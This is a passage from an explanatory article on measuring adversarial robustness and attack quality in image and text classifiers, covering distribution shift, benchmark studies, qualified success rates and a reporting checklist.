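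Adding noise with σ = 1 to the example lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to 92.1%. For a shift of 0.5, ψ is 0.197, so accuracy is at least 92.1 − 19.7 = 72.4% on every distribution within that distance. Without noise, accuracy could fall to 55.7%. For a shift of 1.5, the guarantee is about 37%, worse than guessing, although the noisy classifier would score 81.6% if every point moved 1.5 to the right.

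The guarantee covers overall accuracy, so any single prediction may still change. It also assumes that labels stay the same, because Kumar and colleagues treat the distance between inputs with different labels as infinite. Applying it requires knowing the size of the shift. This is easy for an attack, because each altered image has a known original and the average perturbation size is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. New photographs have no originals, and two pictures of dogs usually differ too much in their pixels for the guarantee to be useful.

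Kumar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring some shifts in other units. For a colour shift, they multiply the red, green and blue values by powers of two and use the length of the vector of exponents as the distance. Doubling the red values and halving the green ones gives exponents of 1 and −1, so the distance is √2 regardless of the pixel distance. One version of their method, which randomly picks a single colour channel, guarantees 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. The approach requires a formula for the change, and they acknowledge that their distances may not suit more complicated shifts such as weather.

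### Do robust models cope better with new photographs?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is one of the largest comparisons of adversarial robustness and accuracy under distribution shift. It tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Some test sets contained unmodified photographs from new sources, and others contained images with artificial noise, blur or adversarial perturbations.

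Their most important new test set was ImageNetV2, for which some of the same researchers had earlier collected new photographs by repeating the process behind the original ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on both, but models do worse on the new one. A model's accuracy on the original predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so a high score on ImageNetV2 may show only that the model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore use effective robustness:

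ρ(f) = accuracy on the shifted set − the accuracy expected from the model's score on the original set.

Relative robustness is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted set after an attempt to make it more robust. Suppose models that score 80% on the original set usually score 68% on the shifted one. If a model scores 80% and 71% after adversarial training, its effective robustness is 3 points because it scores 3 points above the usual 68%. If it scored 74% on the shifted set before the training, its relative robustness is −3 points. The trained model loses less accuracy than usual under the shift, but it was more accurate on the shifted images before training.

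Models' robustness to PGD attacks was almost uncorrelated with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of −0.05). Average accuracy on images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage was only weakly correlated with it (0.24). This is expected from the bound on robust accuracy, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 are new and lie far outside any small pixel budget around the old ones.

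Tests on video frames are closer to the conditions of an attack. Taori and colleagues took a frame from each video and scored the model on whichever it handled worst among that frame and similar ones just before and after it. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But among models with the ResNet-50 architecture, the average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training made the models more consistent from frame to frame, but reduced their ordinary accuracy so much that they usually scored lower on this test than models trained without it.

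Adversarial training can also help with some larger shifts. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did so inconsistently.

### Attacking images that have already shifted

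A deployed model may face a distribution shift and an attacker at the same time. In the worked example, a sensor error of 1.5 reduces accuracy to 84.6%. If an attacker can then move each point by another 0.5, accuracy falls to 74.9%, the average of Φ(0) and Φ(3). The attack lowers accuracy by 9.6 percentage points after the shift but only 4.4 without it, because the shift moves many class A points close to the boundary.

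Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured this combination on 706 models. For CIFAR-10, they used four alternative collections of photographs and 15 kinds of damage, such as fog and noise, at five severity levels. They attacked both the ordinary and the shifted images. The table shows four models, all tested within an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under shift |
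|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CARD-Deck (designed for damaged images) | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| BDM (adversarially trained) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| HAT (adversarially trained) | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| AWP (adversarially trained) | 88.2% | 69.8% | 60.1% | 38.2% |

CARD-Deck is the most accurate of the four on shifted images but has almost no adversarial robustness, so high accuracy under shift doesn't imply robustness to attacks. BDM loses 22.5 points when attacked on ordinary images and 31.6 when attacked on shifted ones. HAT is slightly more robust than AWP on ordinary images but less robust on shifted ones. Its robust accuracy drops by 46 points when the images contain Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9 for the adversarially trained models.

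Across models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy under most shifts well, and robust accuracy predicted robust accuracy under most shifts well. R² (the share of the variation that a straight line explains) was above 0.9 for most of these relationships. But on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy did not predict robust accuracy under shift, and robust accuracy did not predict accuracy under shift. Both relationships were weak on ImageNet. RobustBench had reported a similar straight-line trend, but Li and colleagues note that it was based on 39 models and three shifts.

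Their results are consistent with those of Taori and colleagues. Robust accuracy on ordinary images is a good predictor of robust accuracy on shifted images, but a poor predictor of how well a model performs on new photographs without an attack.

The prediction also becomes less reliable when the attack changes. Robustness to one L∞ budget correlated with robustness to larger budgets and other norms, with R² above 0.7. On CIFAR-10, however, it was almost unrelated to robustness against StAdv, which warps the image, or LPA, which limits LPIPS distance instead of pixel changes. One model ranked 70th on the standard attack but third when the ranking included unfamiliar attacks and images from shifted distributions.

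Li and colleagues extrapolated their linear fits to a model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images and predicted that its robust accuracy under shift would be only 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These ceilings are speculative because the best CIFAR-10 model in their main comparison had only 70.7% robust accuracy, and the trend was weakest among strong models. A score of 100% may also be impossible, because some attacked images no longer match their original label. All the models were image classifiers from 2023 or earlier, so the correlations may not apply to newer systems that handle both images and text.

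### When adversarial training helps under shift

Adversarial training clearly improved accuracy under shift in one study of medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained two models on each of five small-image datasets, one normally and one adversarially. They tested both on clean images, on images with noise, blur and other damage, and on images attacked within an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

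| Dataset and training | Clean | Damaged | Attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Adversarial training lowered scores on clean images of both kinds by more than 10 points and raised scores on damaged ones by over 20. The adversarially trained model for tissue slides did worse on damaged images than under attack, which is possible because the damage can be much larger than 4/255.

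Mouton and colleagues attribute this to nonrobust features, faint patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. To test whether such patterns are informative, they perturbed each training image until a model assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. A new model trained on them still classified 59% of ordinary tissue slides correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. It could only have learned to do this from the faint patterns. On most of the datasets, models trained this way did barely better than chance on damaged images.

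The benefit was not universal, since the adversarially trained model did not do best on damaged chest X-rays in the pneumonia dataset. Mouton and colleagues also did not train any model on damaged images, a simpler remedy that might have closed the gap. CARD-Deck's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that methods designed for damaged images can do very well without adversarial robustness. The shifts in Mouton and colleagues' study were also artificial, so it does not show how the models would perform on scans from another hospital.

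### Spurious correlations

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on cues that stop being predictive when the data distribution shifts. In one dataset of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. A model can do well in training by using the background, and then misclassify a duck standing in a field.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse a simplified version with two features. The core feature always matches the label, while the spurious feature matches it for most of the training data but only half of the test data. They train a linear classifier, perturb the training data to fool it, train a second classifier on the perturbed data and compare both classifiers on the test data.

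The outcome depends on which feature separates the classes more clearly. Suppose the class centres are at −1 and +1 on the core feature and at −3 and +3 on the background, with the same spread. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.5 can move both features by 0.5 towards the other class, leaving centres at ±0.5 and ±2.5. The core feature loses half its separation and the background only a sixth, so the new classifier may rely more on the background. If the core feature had separated the classes more clearly, the same attack would have made it relatively more useful.

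This matches what Wang and colleagues found when nearly all the training data followed the spurious pattern. L∞ perturbations reduced accuracy on the balanced test data if the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly than the core feature, and could increase it if the core feature was clearer. When the correlation was only moderate, L∞ perturbations helped across a wide range of conditions. L2 perturbations gave no consistent benefit. These results show that the trade-off between the two kinds of robustness described in earlier work isn't inevitable. But the experiments used only linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, and it is hard to measure how clearly real features separate the classes. The results therefore offer little help in predicting what will happen with a particular set of photographs.

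### Changes during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model that was trained on a large general dataset, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested 231 models while fine-tuning them, across seven methods.

On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy rose quickly to about 90% with several of the methods. Robust accuracy under a very small L∞ budget of 1/255 also rose at first, to about 25% after about 400 training steps, but then fell to about 10% while ordinary accuracy stayed high. Accuracy under distribution shift reached a plateau and then declined only slightly when models were fine-tuned on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested on other styles.

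A developer who monitored only accuracy under shift could therefore miss a large loss of adversarial robustness. But the researchers measured adversarial robustness on five datasets and accuracy under shift on a sixth, so some of the difference could come from the datasets. They also used no adversarial training, so the results don't show whether a defended model would lose its robustness in the same way.

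### Robust accuracy depends on the dataset

A change to the data that people would consider irrelevant can greatly alter how robust a model becomes. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images towards 0 or 1, which increases the contrast but leaves the objects recognisable. At their level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91. They trained new models on each version of the dataset and tested them on that version.

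With ordinary training, accuracy hardly changed up to level 16. With adversarial training, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Changing only the brightness of the images also greatly affected robust accuracy.

Each model was trained on the kind of images it was tested on, so these figures don't measure accuracy under distribution shift. They show that robust accuracy depends on both the model and the dataset. Contrast may be part of the reason, since changing a pixel by 8/255 may matter less when the objects have stronger contrast. It can't be the whole reason, because Ding and colleagues made versions of MNIST whose classes were equally far apart on average, and the models trained on them still differed in robustness.

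A mathematical example from the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an image has d pixels, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, and in the other, on whether the average of all the pixels is above 0.5. Both tasks have a perfect classifier, but an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can fool it on a share 2ε of inputs in the first task and at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) in the second. For 3,072 pixels and a budget of 8/255, these shares are 6% and at least 92%. In the second task, the average of so many random pixels is nearly always close to 0.5, so a small change to all of them can move it across the boundary.

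A dataset that is harder to classify therefore isn't always a harder test of robustness. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with a version that kept only the outlines. Ordinary models were more accurate on the original pictures (92.7% against 88.3%), but adversarially trained models had much higher robust accuracy on the outlines (86.6% against 65.3%). The robust accuracy of two defences can be compared fairly only if both use the same images, prepared in the same way.

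### Reading error and shift together

A set of adversarial examples falls into one of four broad cases, depending on whether the model's error rate is high or low and whether the shift is large or small. The error rate has to cover every attempted input, because a set that contains only successful examples has an error rate of 100% by definition. The baseline for the error rate is the model's error rate on the original inputs, and the baseline for the shift is the distance between two random samples of unaltered data of the same size.

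| Error | Shift | What it suggests | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | The model overreacts to small changes, or the attack has changed the correct labels | Ask people to label a sample; add random noise of the same size |
| High | Large | The inputs are unfamiliar, damaged or no longer show their original label | Check domain membership and labels; make the same change with the attack switched off |
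| Low | Small | The model is stable near these inputs, or the attack is weak | Try stronger attacks |
| Low | Large | The model copes with the change, or the change is irrelevant to the task | Attack the shifted inputs; try other shifts |

A high error rate with a small shift can indicate classic adversarial examples, depending on how the researcher measured the shift. In the worked example, suppose an attacker moves every point by 4 towards the other class. The two classes swap places, so the set as a whole looks the same as before. A measure that ignores labels, such as FID, would show no shift, while the classifier's error against the original labels would be 97.7%. The correct labels have probably changed too, in which case most of these are not errors. Measuring the distance between each input and its original would reveal the large movement. If people confirm that the correct labels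 have not changed, testing the model with random noise of the same size shows whether it is fragile in general or only in the directions an attacker would choose.

When both error and shift are large, the errors could come from the attack or the change of setting. An attack that redraws photographs with a diffusion model might cause errors because the model being tested handles redrawn pictures badly. Running the same process with the attack switched off separates the two effects. In the earlier example with the faulty sensor, the shift alone lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 84.6%, and the attack then reduced it to 74.9%. Attributing the whole drop to the attack would more than double its apparent effect.

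Low error under an attack that causes only a small shift is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that randomly moved each point 0.5 to the left or right would leave the example classifier with 96.3% accuracy, although its robust accuracy is 93.3%. People should also label a sample of the inputs scored as correct, since the attack may have changed their true labels.

Low error under a large shift may mean the model is robust to that shift, but the shift could also have made the task easier. If every point in the example moves 1.5 further from the other class, accuracy rises to 99.98%, but this doesn't show how accurate the model would be if the points moved the other way. A model that classifies foggy photographs well may still fail when someone attacks them, so developers should rerun the attack starting from the foggy images.

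## Combining the measures and comparing attacks

Different attacks can score best on the measures described so far. The qualified success rate combines these measures input by input. It is the share of attempted inputs that fool the model, keep their correct label and meet the stated plausibility criterion.

Suppose two attacks each alter the same 1,000 photographs. Attack A fools the model with 900 of them. Of those 900, 60% keep their true label, and 40% of the ones that keep it also look genuine. Attack B fools the model with 500, of which 90% keep their true label, and 80% of the ones that keep it also look genuine.

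| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fooled the model | 900 | 500 |
| Also kept the correct label | 540 | 450 |
| Also looked genuine | 216 | 360 |

The qualified success rates are 21.6% for A and 36.0% for B, although A's ordinary success rate is almost twice as high. As a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "among",

qualified success rate = P(fooled) × P(label kept | fooled) × P(looks genuine | fooled and label kept).

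### Percentages from separate samples

Each percentage in the formula must be conditional, meaning it covers only the inputs that passed the previous checks. Suppose instead that one group of people finds that 60% of A's successes keep their label, and another group, looking at a different sample, finds that 40% of A's successes look genuine. Multiplying these figures still gives 216 images, but this assumes that the two properties are unrelated.

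Whether an image looks genuine and whether it kept its label may be closely related. When an attack redraws a 3, the most convincing images may be those that have become a clean 8. If no image has both properties, A's qualified success rate is zero. If every genuine-looking image also kept its label, 40% of A's 900 successes qualify, or 360. For B, the separate rates are 90% and 80%, so between 350 and 400 images qualify. Because the ranges for A and B overlap, the separate samples can't establish which attack is better.

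Percentages that include failed attempts can mislead even more. Given 1,000 images, an attack might fool the model on 300 by ruining them and return the other 700 unchanged. Then 70% of its images look genuine and 70% keep their label, but its qualified success rate is zero because none of those 700 images fools the model.

### Estimating the rate from an audit

People don't have to check every success. Researchers can draw a random sample of the successes and have people judge both the label and the plausibility of each one. If 48 of 200 sampled successes from A qualify, the estimate is

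(900 / 1,000) × (48 / 200) = 0.9 × 0.24 = 21.6%.

The standard error of the 24% is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200) = 0.030, so the 95% margin for the qualified success rate is 0.9 × 1.96 × 0.030 = 0.053, or about 5 percentage points. If 144 of 200 sampled successes from B qualify, B's qualified success rate is 36.0%, plus or minus about 3 points. The gap of 14.4 points is well beyond the combined margin of about 6. Distinguishing attacks with closer rates requires a larger audit. For example, people would have to check about 550 of A's 900 successes to measure its rate to within 2 points.

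This margin covers only random sampling error, not mistakes by the people or models that judge the sample. Unaltered inputs should go through the same checks. If people accept only 80% of real photographs as genuine, even an attack with flawless images would lose about a fifth of its successes.

### Giving every attack the same conditions

Two qualified success rates are comparable only if the attacks had the same victim model, inputs, perturbation budget and query limit. The plausibility threshold must also match, since TextFooler's lead over GeneticAttack disappeared when Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints.

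Attack success rates can mislead when they cover different sets of images. In *DEEPSEC*, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019 to compare 16 attacks and 13 defences, two attacks on the same defence had success rates of 39% and 16.3%. Carlini (2019) points out in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that the first rate covered only the 134 images that had already fooled an undefended model, while the second covered all 1,000. The first attack therefore had about 52 known successes and the second had 163, so the attack with the lower rate may well be the stronger one.

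An attack's success rate can also vary by chance from run to run. Carlini ran the platform's version of FGSM, a simple one-step gradient attack, 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. A five-point difference between single runs of two attacks would therefore be little evidence that one is better.

Attacks with the same step limit can use different amounts of computation, because one may query the model twice per step and another many more times. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts every forward pass, which computes the model's output, and every backward pass, which computes a gradient. Its software also keeps the best adversarial example an attack finds within the limit, whereas many implementations return the last one they tried.

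The limit also has to be high enough to test a defence properly. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarial training looked much more effective against a search through at most 8,192 altered texts than against a search through up to 131,072.

However, identical settings aren't always fair. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with its confidence setting at zero because the other attacks had no such setting. A real attacker might choose a higher value, and the paper limits its conclusions to the settings it used. It is fairer to give each attack the same amount of tuning on inputs not used in the final test, then fix its settings before that test.

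### Single scores

A single score makes ranking easy, but the same score can describe very different attacks. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a contest whose early rounds used the formula

score = 100 × success rate × √(1 − FID/200) × √(1 − 2(LPIPS − 0.2)).

The formula treats LPIPS values below 0.2 as 0.2. An attack that always succeeds, with an FID of 72 and an LPIPS of 0.38, scores 100 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64. An attack that succeeds 64% of the time and leaves no measurable damage also scores 64. The formula also has the problem of separate samples, because it doesn't measure whether the images that fooled the model are the ones that look good.

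The final round came closer to a qualified success rate. For each image that fooled the model, five people voted on whether its meaning had survived and five rated its quality against the original. An image scored 0 if its meaning had changed. Otherwise, its score was its average quality rating divided by 5, so 1,000 images rated 2 counted as much as 400 rated 5.

Of the five leading teams, GoodAdv came fourth on the last machine score but second in the human round, though the two rounds used different images. The organisers credit the visual quality of its images. The winning team's account suggests instead that GoodAdv did well by fooling the model more often. It gives an average quality of 2.85 out of 5 for the winner's images and 2.3 for GoodAdv's. With final scores of 2,210 and 2,114 out of 5,000, those averages imply that the winner fooled the model on about 78% of the images and GoodAdv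 on about 92%. The final scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

Another kind of single score summarises an attack's performance over many budgets. The main measure in *AttackBench*, called optimality, compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack fools it on every image,

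optimality = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best attack),

where "area" means the area under a graph of robust accuracy for budgets from 0 to ε₀. An optimality of 1 means that the attack matches the best one on every image.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly. Attack P needs perturbations of size 1, 2, 6 and 8 to fool it, and attack Q needs 2, 4, 3 and 6. The best attack needs 1, 2, 3 and 6, so ε₀ is 6. Each area is the average perturbation size, with anything above 6 counted as 6. That gives 3.75 for both P and Q and 3 for the best attack, so both P and Q have an optimality of (6 − 3.75)/(6 − 3) = 0.75. But at a budget of 2, P succeeds on two images and Q on one, while at a budget of 4, P succeeds on two and Q on three.

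Optimality scores can reveal faulty code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack APGD scored 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another. But optimality depends only on perturbation size, so an attack can score well even when its images no longer fit their original labels.

### Combining ranks

Averaging an attack's ranks on several measures avoids having to combine decibels with percentages, but it discards the size of each difference. A lead of 0.001 in LPIPS counts as much as a lead of 20 points in success rate. Averaging also counts nearly the same property twice if the ranking includes closely related measures, such as PSNR and L2 distance.

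The order of two attacks by average rank can depend on which other attacks are in the comparison. Suppose attack A beats attack B on three measures and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A comes first. Now add attack C, which comes last on the first three measures and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now comes first.

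Averaging can also mix unrelated goals. Fazlija and colleagues found that fooling several models and fooling people were largely separate goals, so an average of an attack's ranks on the two would not show how well it did on either. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes 23 metrics and reports them separately. This preserves more information, but none of the metrics checks whether the original label is still correct. The three visibility metrics also cover only successful examples, so each attack's averages come from a different set of images.

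### Trade-off curves

*DEEPSEC* reported in 2019 that more successful attacks tend to be easier to perceive. Carlini found significant errors in all four of its attack implementations that he examined, so this evidence was weak. Zhao and colleagues later found a similar pattern among transfer attacks with the same budget. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* argues that the shared budget caused much of this pattern.

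The paper draws a curve for each attack by varying its L∞ budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotting success against each image-quality metric. One attack Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. At the usual budget of 16/255, PGD's changes were less visible than those of stronger attacks on most metrics, but it succeeded only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks reached 32% with much smaller budgets, and at that point their images scored better than PGD's. For each attack, a larger budget brings more successes but also more visible changes.

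The paper also proposes ST, an addition to existing attacks that penalises the largest pixel change during the search. This probably leaves fewer pixels at the limit of the budget. The table shows three of the seven attacks tested, all at 16/255.

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 40.9 |
| PGD with ST | 32.3% | 0.128 | 42.5 |
| MI | 42.9% | 0.289 | 59.9 |
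| MI with ST | 44.2% | 0.198 | 57.7 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 143.2 |
| OPS with ST | 95.7% | 0.257 | 136.0 |

ST improved PGD's success rate and eight of its nine quality metrics but made its FID slightly worse, so strictly speaking, neither version dominates the other. As researchers add more measures, fewer attacks dominate one another, until hardly any do and the curves no longer give a ranking.

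The success rates also need careful reading because they average results on seven victim models and the surrogate, the model used to build the examples. If PGD always fools the surrogate, its 32% average means it fools the seven victim models only about 22% of the time. The researchers also tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each attack, which gave the new versions an extra advantage.

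They acknowledge that they relied on metrics and did not ask people. Liu and colleagues found a gap between metrics and what people notice, so the curves don't establish that the images would pass as genuine. A curve can also plot the qualified success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40%, 70% and 95% of inputs at three increasing budgets, and 90%, 70% and 30% of those successes qualify. Its qualified success rate is 36%, then 49%, then 28.5%, so testing at only the largest budget would miss its best result.

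### Usefulness as training data

Sinha and colleagues challenge all these ways of judging attacks. They assess a synthetic attack by whether training on its examples helps a model resist attacks that people write later. Their main test used ANLI, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote ANLI's statements in three rounds, each meant to fool a stronger model than the last.

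The researchers trained a large version of BERT on the human attacks from round 1. They then added synthetic examples based on those attacks and tested the model on all three rounds. TextFooler and BERT-Attack swap words, while CT-GAN generates text with a GAN. Their two new methods, direct imitation (DI) and ICE, imitate the human attackers. DI trains a language model to write statements like the attackers' own. ICE, which adds a small classifier to steer each word towards the intended label, tends to remix phrases from earlier attacks.

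The first three columns of figures in the table give the trained model's accuracy. The researchers checked the labels of 100 examples from each of three methods. The success rate covers only correctly labeled examples, tested against the model trained on the human attacks alone.

| Examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Correct labels | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | – | – |
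| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 51% | 98% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% | – | – |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% | – | – |
| DI | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 39% | 87% |
| ICE | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 78% | 88% |

ICE raised accuracy on round 2 by 10.9 points, and DI raised it on round 3 by 10.8. These are large gains, though guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. DI did not improve accuracy on any round when it learned from ordinary statements instead of human attacks.

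TextFooler scored better than DI on the usual measures, yet DI's examples helped on round 2 and TextFooler's did harm. TextFooler had a higher success rate and more correct labels, and its examples were more similar to the round 2 attacks according to MAUVE, which compares two collections of text. TextFooler still scores higher when success and label preservation are combined, since 0.51 × 0.98 = 50% of its examples met both criteria, compared with 0.39 × 0.87 = 34% of DI's.

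This comparison shows that the measures can fail, but not that they are unrelated to usefulness. ICE had by far the most correct labels and the largest gain on round 2. Sinha and colleagues report no significant correlation between the measures and accuracy, but their p-values imply that they had only three datasets for label noise, four for success rate and seven for similarity. With three datasets, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant. The correlation between success rate and round 1 accuracy was −0.98. With four datasets, its p-value would be 0.02, so the printed 0.20 is probably a misprint. If so, a higher success rate was significantly correlated with lower accuracy on that round.

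Training on TextFooler's examples cut accuracy on two sets of ordinary statements from 82% to 13% and from 77% to 7%, far below what guessing would achieve. The model had got nearly all of these examples wrong before, so it may have learned to reverse its old answers. Mixing in ordinary examples might have prevented this. Training on examples from DI and ICE also lowered accuracy on ordinary statements, by 7 to 11 points.

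The usefulness of adversarial examples depends on the whole training set, including its size, as well as on the quality of each example. With DI, accuracy on round 2 rose from 31.6% with 1,000 synthetic examples to 39.1% with 850,000, then fell to 37.9% with 1.6 million.

A second test, on hate speech, gave weaker results. Sinha and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. ICE raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on the next round of human attacks and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the round after that, but these gains are about the size of the uncertainty. DI did not improve the AUC on either round.

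The human attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to fool the newly trained models. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models, and the result may not apply to them. The result is a strong reason to measure usefulness directly when an attack's purpose is to produce training data. It is much weaker evidence against using the qualified success rate to measure a security threat, since an example can deceive a deployed system without being good training data.

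### Reporting checklist

- State the purpose of the attack and the criteria an example must meet.
- Name the victim model and its version, and say what the attacker knows about it.
- Use the same inputs for every attack and give the number attempted, including failures.
- State the perturbation budget and its norm, the query limit, the number of attempts per input, the software version and how much tuning each attack received.
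- Save the examples in their final form before testing them, then count how many fool the model, how many of those keep their label and how many of those are plausible.
- Describe the audit: its sample size, the questions, who answered them, how they settled disagreements and how unaltered inputs scored.
- Give the qualified success rate with its margin of error, alongside the separate measures behind it.
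- Show results at several budgets, and publish randomly chosen examples instead of the best ones.
- If the examples are for training, report accuracy on later attacks and on ordinary inputs.
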